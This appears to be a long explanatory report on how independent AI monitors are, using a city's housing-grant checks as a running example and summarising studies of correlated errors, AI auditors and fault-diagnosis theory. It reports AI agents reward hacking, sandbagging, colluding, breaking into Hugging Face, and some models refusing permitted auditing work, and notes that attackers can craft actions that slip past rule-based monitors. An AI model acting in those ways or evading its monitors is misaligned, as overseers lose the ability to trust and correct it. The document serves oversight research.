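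Keeping teams apart can make specification errors more likely to survive. Airbus used diverse software on the A320 and its successors, but Boeing rejected it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. To keep this defence, the city could let builders question the people who wrote the rules, and send each correction to every team, while keeping the teams' designs separate. Knight and Leveson handled questions this way, by email.

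In the flight-planning system, the specification was correct. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer left that part of the logic out of the code. Both systems ran that code, so they shared the same fault of method. People can also use the same method without copying code, as the programmers who compared cosines did. AI monitors may share a base model that several vendors have adapted, or they may use models from different companies that were trained in similar ways.

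*Infrastructure* includes the servers, networks and queues around the monitors. The message queue didn't cause the first shutdown at NATS, but it undid every restart. The city's equivalent might be a case-management system that never delivers certain files. Two excellent monitors would both miss the wrong decisions in those files, and their results on the other files would look normal.

*Institutions* decide which checks exist and who can change them. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, audited none of the upgrades to the flight-planning system, largely because they made no significant functional changes and because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. It was right about safety, but the review panel recommended that it also give enough weight to lost airspace capacity when choosing what to audit. An extra layer of checks can therefore miss a problem whose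 harm falls outside its mandate.

### Mapping weaknesses before a failure

Designers can look for shared weaknesses before they have any data on failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for them in seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers hope to combine several techniques so that if one fails, another still works.

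For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether it might fail under each of seven conditions. Five of the techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements; the same method with feedback from another AI; weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model; debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge; and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. They judged these five as follows:

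| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept extra cost or lower performance | – | – | – | unclear | – |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | – |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | may fail | may fail | may fail | – | may fail |
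| AI systems collude | – | may fail | may fail | may fail | – |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | – |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | – |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

The first three techniques have nearly identical columns. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the training process they share, so using all three would add less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so they are a more promising pair if developers can combine them. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Such systems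 would probably perform considerably worse.

The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and did not test the techniques together. Their text and table disagree in places. For example, the table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, but the text says that both may occur. A mark in the table means only that a technique might fail under a condition. Two techniques with the same mark could fail on different cases, so the table cannot supply a correlation for the formula.

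The city could draw up a similar table with its monitors as columns and causes as rows, such as a false payroll record, a misread income rule or a lost attachment. If the rule checker, the AI reader and the caseworkers all rely on payroll records, every cell in the false-record row is marked, and a fourth monitor that also relies on them would only add another marked cell. An inspector who visited a random sample of households and asked about their work would add a blank cell to that row, even if the inspector missed more wrong decisions overall than any other monitor. The city would then need failure data to decide which fully marked rows matter most, since a false payroll record might turn up every week and a lost attachment once a year.

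## How independent are AI monitors of one another?

Researchers have been collecting this kind of failure data on AI monitors since 2025. They have found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The mistakes made by a list of rules and an AI model overlap much less, at least on some of the material tested so far.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two AI models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and found that they matched 60% of the time. Helm questions have three wrong answers, so random choices would match a third of the time. It also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.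 Most of these questions offer ten answers, and the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Other things being equal, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

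This measure is of limited use for a monitor that can only flag or pass, because two such monitors that are both wrong about a decision have necessarily given the same verdict. The city needs to know how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers this too. *Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

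κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two of the city's monitors each miss 10 of the 100 wrong decisions. If they were independent, they would give the same verdict on 82 of them, with both catching 81 and both missing one. If they miss 6.8 of the same decisions, as in the example with the irregular incomes, they agree on 93.6, and κ is (0.936 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.64. For questions with more than two answers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

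Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band that came from different developers. On both question sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which is a problem even with a single monitor. In their test, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, and the bias remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If the city's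 allocator and monitor run on similar models, the monitor may miss more of the allocator's errors than its general accuracy suggests.

Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Studies from 2026 cover newer models and measure what happens when several of them vote.

### Twenty employers with AI screening

Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to an allocation decision. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the employers used a varied set of models, about 20% got none.

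That 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the work. Even employers who all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%. A comparison with human ratings is more informative. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé–job pairs by hand and calculated how far each model's rating was from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, these deviations correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. If one model underrated an applicant, a model from another company would therefore probably do so too, although suitability is partly a matter of opinion.

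Accuracy can matter more than diversity. In a further simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, employers were most successful at hiring the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models made more similar errors than models drawn at random.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

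To express how much the nine votes were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95. The city could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, by adding more judges with that correlation.

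Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task of choosing the better explanation for a sequence of events, and on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5. Majority voting was much less accurate than it would have been with independent judges:

| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for nine independent judges |
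|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every task, but nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the correct answers. On the first set, the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so a city would still do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction.

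Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the first set, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 AI judges that checked labels for online shopping products, and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one was more accurate than any of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than rewording the instructions to a model already on the panel. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44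 within families and 0.39 between them. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

### A second judge or a list of rules

Effective votes describe how well a panel does on average. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, the city also needs to know how often all the monitors miss the same wrong decision. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. An agent with access to a company's computers might propose a command that deletes a database or publishes a password.

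Yang used 1,119 proposed actions with known correct verdicts, including 560 that a monitor should block. One monitor was a list of 174 rules, each a text pattern typical of some kind of action. The other four were AI judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Two of the pairs had these results:

| Pair | Dangerous actions that each missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
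|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |

The two judges, Opus and Haiku, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 49% and the rules also missed 12%.

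To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts their results into *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent monitors that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%. One such judge would let through 10.5% of dangerous actions and two independent ones would let through 1.1%, so a pair that lets through 5.2% is worth something between one layer and two:

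n = ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 = 1.32

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119:

n = ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) = −4.38 ÷ −2.13 = 2.06

Adding a second judge contributes about a third of an independent layer, while adding the rules contributes a whole one. The total for the rules and one judge is slightly above 2 because they shared one fewer miss than predicted, which could easily be chance. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using a judge from another company made little difference. Yang later added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

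The measure can be misleading if one monitor is much weaker than the other. Suppose monitor A misses 50% of wrong decisions and monitor B misses 5%, all of which A misses too. A then catches nothing that B misses, but g is about 16% and the formula gives 1.62 layers instead of 1. Yang therefore publishes the lowest possible value beside each result. For the rules and one judge, this lowest value was usually close to 1, so unequal miss rates do not explain the high scores on the full set of actions.

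Yang's results also depend on what counts as a catch. The judges could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning or refer it to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions, and only 5 got past all four judges. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, and 19 got past all four judges, more than got past the rules combined with any single judge. In the city, referring a case to a caseworker helps only if the caseworker has time to read the file.

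A monitor's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Yang added a fourth monitor to each possible panel of three judges, counting referrals as misses. On average, the rule list caught 21.5 dangerous actions that the panel had missed, while a fourth judge caught 5.5. Yang then added patterns for cloud computing to the rule list. Its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any of the panels had missed.

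### Unfamiliar cases and what remains unproved

The rules did much worse on unfamiliar material. Yang wrote the rule list for an earlier project, tuned it on one of the three collections of test actions and patched it after finding gaps with another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two collections, but 46 of 87 (53%) in the third, which covered areas the default rules weren't designed for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. A monitor with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

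Yang also tested the monitors on 558 risky commands from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the three judges in this test each missed between 336 and 407. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Pairs of judges were even less independent, at less than a fifth of the way.

Yang also did not establish independence on the main set of actions. Failing to find a correlation may just mean that there were too few cases to reveal one. Yang therefore used a stricter test, which required that a miss by the judge change the odds of a miss by the rules by no more than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed, and three could not have passed with the available data even if the monitors had been perfectly independent. With GPT-5.5, a miss by the judge could plausibly have changed the odds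 of a miss by the rules to anywhere from about a third of normal to ten times normal.

All these results come from actions that nobody had adapted to get past the monitors. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and an applicant who learns what the city's monitors look for could similarly tailor an application to get past them.

### Similar training or hard cases

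AI monitors might fail together because they learned from similar data by similar methods, or because some cases are hard for everyone. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such hard cases are enough to produce correlated errors. If the cause is similar training, a caseworker or a rule check could catch what the AI monitors miss. If the cases are hard for everyone, the city needs better evidence, such as from a home visit.

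Kohli and Yang both tried to measure how much difficulty contributes, and they got very different answers. Kohli ranked sentence pairs by how much the hundred people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained about 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test when it was split into three levels, and 13% to 34% across the datasets when it was split into ten. Yang ranked actions by how many of the other monitors missed them. Difficulty then explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which monitors Yang included and how referrals were counted.

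Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. A case that confuses AI models but not people is easy by Kohli's definition and hard by Yang's. If similar training gives many models the same blind spot, Yang's method counts it as difficulty. Kohli's method can miss real difficulty, because a certain kind of text could be hard for any reader without causing much disagreement among people. Yang concludes that the data cannot show how much is due to difficulty.

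Other evidence suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 sentence pairs, and about half of the mistakes were false findings of contradiction, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. Errors that lean in one direction look more like a shared bias than confusion. The matching wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' data also fit this explanation, although some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, and that it rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained further to follow instructions.

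Comparisons with people and with rules also suggest that AI judges share errors for reasons beyond the difficulty of the cases. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models provided. Kohli drew each vote separately from the answers people gave, so the estimate includes the effect of hard cases but not of any habits that particular people share. In Yang's main test, the actions that Opus missed were hard for AI judges but no harder than average for the rules.

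None of this shows that training data cause the correlation. A direct test would require making a model less similar to the others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error, and this happens most often with accurate models.

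### How much a single AI auditor catches

The benefit of a second monitor also depends on how good each monitor is. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published records of AI agents at work, and people had checked many of these records for misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used the records to test five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests covered *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do.

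At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent records, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its written reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that sandbags on its own. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing at all. In a two-of-three arrangement, a refusal would leave the city missing a verdict.

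A 5% false alarm rate would be a heavy burden for the city. An auditor that caught 80 of the 100 wrong decisions each month would also flag 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so 86% of its flags would be mistaken. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio is better than the city's, but at a 5% false alarm rate, about 3% of records would have to involve misconduct to produce it, and only 1% of the city's decisions are wrong.

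Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuited to situations where nearly every case matters, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The city could make such an estimate from the 575 flags, which cover 5.75% of all decisions. If it knows that the auditor flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, the share of wrong decisions is (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the true false alarm rate were 5.5%, the same flags would imply a share of only about 0.3%. When errors are rare, the city therefore needs to know the false alarm rate precisely to get a reliable estimate.

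A second auditor would help less than its own miss rate suggests. If two auditors each missed 20% of sandbagging and were independent, 4% would get past both. If the two were together worth only 1.32 independent layers, like Haiku and Opus, about 12% would (0.2^1.32).

An auditor may also lack independence from the system it audits. Hall and Thompson cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

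### From commands and exam questions to housing grants

If the correlations from these studies held for the city's monitors, each of which misses 10 wrong decisions a month, two of them would have the following results:

| Pair of monitors | Correlation of errors | Wrong decisions that both miss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitors | 0 | 1 |
| Rules and an AI judge (Yang, median) | 0.01 | 1.1 |
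| AI judges from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| AI judges, average of all pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| AI judges (Yang, median) | 0.43 | 4.9 |
| AI judges from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8 |

Yang's figures here count referrals as misses. The figures for AI judges are surprisingly close, given that the studies covered shopping labels, sentence pairs and computer commands. For planning purposes, the city could reasonably assume that a second AI monitor will miss about half of what the first one misses. It shouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because Kohli's and *SynthAVE*'s correlations cover every kind of error, and the city would need separate figures for misses and false alarms.

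Monitors of grants might do better or worse than this. In Kohli's and Yang's tests, every judge read the same text. Zanolini's payment experiment suggests that the city could make its monitors' errors more independent by giving them different sources. But the texts in Kohli's and Yang's tests contained everything a judge needed, whereas a forged payslip does not.

Yang's result for rules is the hardest to apply to the city. Yang's rules flag suspicious text, and no list of dangerous commands can be complete. The city's rules define eligibility, so a correct check of accurate records would find every payment to a household with an income above the £2,000 limit. It would still miss every wrong decision that breaks no written rule. If the check took its income figures from the same payroll record as the AI monitor, a false record would lead both to the wrong result, and Yang's near-zero correlation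 would no longer apply.

The résumé test comes closest to the city's work, because people compete for something scarce and there is no answer key. But the models in that test made selections rather than checking someone else's. An AI monitor that sees the allocator's decision and reasoning might be swayed by them, or might notice a gap it would have missed from the file alone.

The city will therefore have to measure the overlap on its own decisions, which takes more cases than it might expect. Out of 100 known wrong decisions, two independent monitors would both miss one on average, and two typical AI monitors would both miss four or five, so a count of two or three would not show clearly whether the city's monitors were independent. With 560 wrong decisions, as in Yang's study, the averages would be about 6 and 25, which are easy to tell apart. But only 1% of the city's decisions are wrong,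 so caseworkers would have to reread about 56,000 randomly chosen files to find 560 errors. At ten minutes per file, that would take more than 9,000 hours. The city therefore has good reason to look for ways to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers.

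## What can monitors learn by checking one another?

The city can have its monitors recheck samples of one another's verdicts even when it doesn't know the right answers. When two monitors disagree about a refusal, at least one of them is wrong. A third monitor could settle the disagreement only if it is reliable, and checking its reliability seems to require a fourth monitor.

### Where the chain of monitors ends

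The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) points out that if every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

Hurwicz offers several ways to end the chain of guards who themselves need guarding. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A payment system can similarly block any suspension that lacks the required log entry. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls *intervenors*, follow the rules unsupervised and have enough power or standing to make others follow them. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, and have a reason to because the corruption harms them. Ambition can also motivate officials to enforce the rules. In one agency, staff took bribes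 and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials caught them in a sting operation that also advanced the officials' careers.

The chain can also close into a circle. With three guards, the first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Hurwicz says this works if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the guards could collude, partly because each has some indirect control over the guard who watches him.

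Strulovici also shows that a long chain of purely self-interested monitors fails if neighbours can bribe each other. Each monitor in the model can investigate whether the one before made a false accusation. An accuser who faces a £2,000 fine would pay up to £2,000 for silence, so the reward for exposing him must be at least that much. But a reward that large tempts the monitor to accuse him without investigating. If the next monitor always investigates but detects only half of all false accusations, the fine must be £4,000 to remove that temptation, and the next monitor's reward must be at least £4,000 too. Ten links later, the reward exceeds £4 million. If monitors investigate only some of the time, the rewards can grow more slowly, but Strulovici proves that no limited budget can keep such a chain honest when detection is imperfect. Somebody in the chain therefore has to behave well for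 reasons other than money, as Hurwicz's intervenors do.

### Paying a monitor for the right answer

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, uses one monitor, with no second monitor to check the first. In the paper's example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the count. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking.

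In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to find out which report will earn his pay.

Whether Bob counts depends on how much he is paid for correct reports. Suppose each count takes effort worth £5 to him, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If every correct report earns the same amount, Bob can say "no mismatch" every night and be right nine times out of ten. Counting makes him right the tenth time too, which is worth the effort only if a correct report pays more than £50. Rahman also describes a contract that pays more for the rarer answer. Ann could pay £6.67 for a correct "no mismatch" and £60 for a correct "mismatch". Bob would then average £6 a night by repeating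 either answer without counting. Counting would earn him an average of £12 a night, or £7 after subtracting his effort, so he would count.

Ann asks Bob a question whose answer she already knows, so nobody else needs to check his reports. She might still miss some shortcuts. Rahman argues that a shortcut she could never detect does no harm, because it must produce the same reports as a proper count whatever is in the till, and so would also reveal a theft. Bob might switch to an even easier shortcut, but if he has a finite number of options, he eventually runs out of easier ones.

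The contract has weaknesses that would matter if a city used it to pay a firm for reviewing files. If Ann took money only one night in 100, the contract would have to pay Bob about £600 for correctly reporting a mismatch. Bob would also go unpaid if somebody else robbed the till, though he would still do best to report the mismatch because he could not tell that theft from one of Ann's. If anyone told him when Ann had taken money, he could earn his pay without counting. Rahman acknowledges that the contracts do not withstand this kind of collusion.

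Such payments discourage reviewers from saving effort and suppliers from saving money by running a cheaper model. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) applies similar economics to AI agents that respond to rewards and finds that a supervising agent adds a second layer of incentive problems. But an AI monitor can also miss wrong decisions because of a fault, which payments cannot fix.

### Three monitors in a ring

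Engineers studied faults of this kind in computers whose parts test one another. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) presents a model in which each test ends in a pass or a fail. When a sound unit tests another, the result is always correct, but when a faulty unit does, the result may be right or wrong. Someone then works out which units are faulty from the whole pattern of results, called the *syndrome*.

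In the city, monitor A could test B by rechecking a sample of its verdicts. Suppose that A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If at most one monitor is faulty, these are the possible results:

| Faulty monitor | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass or fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass or fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | pass or fail |

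No pattern fits two rows, so the results always identify a single faulty monitor. For example, suppose that B passes C and C fails A. If C were faulty, B would be faulty too, because it passed a faulty monitor. At most one monitor is faulty, so C must be sound and A must be faulty.

Now suppose that both A and B are faulty. C correctly fails A, but the other two results could be anything. If the city still assumes at most one fault, it will reach these conclusions:

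| A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A | The city's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | fail | A is faulty (true, but B is faulty too) |
| fail | pass | fail | A is faulty (true, but B is faulty too) |
| pass | fail | fail | C is faulty (false) |
| fail | fail | fail | More than one monitor is faulty (true) |

In the third row, the city blames C, the only sound monitor. These are the results to expect if A and B have the same fault, because A applies the same mistaken standard to B's cases and passes B, while both disagree with C. If the city switched off whichever monitor it blamed, it would be left with the two faulty ones.

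More tests among the same three monitors would not help. *The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (2021) states that test results can reliably distinguish two possible sets of faulty units only if a unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to just one of them. Here the possible sets are C alone and A with B, so no monitor is outside both. Even if each monitor tested the other two, the results could fit either explanation.

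### How many monitors it takes

To identify up to t faulty monitors, a system needs at least 2t + 1 monitors, and at least t others must test each one. Preparata and colleagues prove the first requirement by dividing 2t monitors into two halves. Suppose every monitor passes the members of its own half and fails the members of the other. Either half could be the faulty one, and the results don't show which. The second requirement holds because if fewer than t monitors tested monitor A, they could all be faulty, and A could then be either faulty or sound without the total exceeding t faults.

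Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that meeting both requirements is enough if no two units test each other. The ring of three satisfies this condition for one fault. To identify two faults, the city could arrange five monitors in a circle and have each test the next two, which takes ten tests.

The city could run fewer tests by arranging the five monitors in a ring, with each testing only the next one. With up to two faults, the results may not identify both faulty monitors, but Preparata and colleagues show that they always identify at least one. The city could repair that monitor and run the tests again. With more faults, a single ring still saves tests but needs more monitors. For seven faults, Preparata and colleagues give a bound of 21 monitors in a ring, compared with a minimum of 15 when each monitor may test several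 others.

The city always has to choose t before it reads the results. If t is too low, the results sometimes show it, as when all three monitors in the ring fail one another, but the pattern that points to C does not show it.

### When sound monitors make mistakes

The model also assumes that a sound monitor never makes a mistake in a test, which is unrealistic for monitors that miss 10% of wrong decisions. In *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) describe later models that drop this assumption. In their own model, a test can find a computer "correct" or "suspect", but never definitely failed, because a slow computer looks the same as one that has crashed. They advise against calling a computer suspect after a single missed deadline.

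For the city, a failed test likewise becomes evidence of a fault rather than proof. Suppose a sound monitor fails a faulty one in 90% of tests and wrongly fails another sound one in 5%. In a ring of three sound monitors, about one round in seven would include at least one wrongful fail (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%).

Suppose also that each monitor has a 1% chance of being faulty, and that C is sound. The odds that A is faulty start at 1 to 99, and each time C fails A, they rise by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. The probability that A is faulty is about 15% after one fail, 77% after two in a row, and 98% after three.

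These figures hold only if C's mistakes are independent from one test to the next. If C misreads irregular incomes, it may fail a sound monitor every time the sample contains many of them, and repeating the test will make the city more confident in the wrong conclusion. Testing A with a monitor that works differently would then be more useful than a third test by C.

### When the monitors have to agree among themselves

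So far, one person has collected all the results. If the monitors instead have to reach a common decision by sending each other messages, a faulty one can do more damage, because it may send different messages to different monitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all attack or all retreat, even though some generals may be traitors. Engineers now call faults that can produce any behaviour *Byzantine*.

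Suppose a housing grant consists of a rent payment, controlled by monitor B, and a deposit, controlled by monitor C. The household needs both, so B and C must take the same action. Monitor A evaluates the case and sends its result to B and C. B receives "hold", but C reports to B that it received "pay".

Either C is faulty and misreported a verdict of "hold", in which case B should follow A and hold the rent, or A is faulty and sent two different verdicts. B can't tell these cases apart, so it has to hold the rent in both. By the same reasoning, C has to pay the deposit because it received "pay" from A. If A is faulty, the city therefore pays the deposit and withholds the rent. Lamport and colleagues prove that no procedure for three members avoids this kind of failure.

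A fourth monitor solves the problem. B, C and D each relay A's message to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If A sends "hold" to B and C but "pay" to D, all three end up with two reports of "hold" and one of "pay", so they all hold. If A is working correctly and D is faulty, B and C each have two accurate reports, which outvote whatever D sends.

In general, a group of monitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f faulty ones, so more than two-thirds must be sound. Sharing a single verdict among four monitors, one of which may be faulty, takes nine messages. With seven monitors, two of which may be faulty, the same method takes 156.

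The city can usually avoid this expense. If every monitor sends its verdict to one payment system, which counts the votes and acts once, 2f + 1 monitors are enough, because f + 1 sound votes outnumber f faulty ones. This assumes that the payment system works, that all the monitors judge the same file, and that the sound ones reach the right answer. Digital signatures also make three monitors enough for this kind of agreement. If nobody can forge A's signature, B and C can exchange the signed verdicts they received from A. If one is "hold" and the other is "pay", they prove that A is at fault, and B and C can fall back on a default set in advance, such as holding the grant.

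Sound monitors may disagree about decisions that have no clear right answer. If two sound monitors split on whether a household has a safe place to live, a faulty third one decides the vote. Lamport and colleagues accept this outcome in "The Byzantine Generals Problem", because neither plan can be called bad when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That may be true of a borderline application, but not of a split that arose because one monitor overlooked an eviction notice.

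Agreement also does not correct false information. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods guarantee only that all non-faulty members use the same input, which may itself be meaningless. They recommend separate input devices for anything important, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

### Which monitors can fail together

The formulas above limit how many monitors may fail and treat all groups of that size as equally likely to fail. When monitors share data, it makes more sense to list the groups that could fail together. Researchers in distributed computing call such a list a *fail-prone system*.

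Suppose that the city has five monitors checking a grant. Three of them read the payroll database, one reads bank records and one contacts the employer. The city could require a majority of the five to approve the grant, or it could require approval from monitors that read at least two separate sources. The rules give different results when the payroll database is wrong:

| Household | Three payroll monitors | Bank monitor | Employer monitor | Majority vote | Two-source rule |
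|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible, but payroll omits its wages | pass | flag | flag | pays (wrong) | holds |
| Eligible, but payroll lists a job that has ended | flag | pass | pass | holds (wrong) | pays |
| Ineligible, but the bank record is incomplete | flag | pass | flag | holds | holds |

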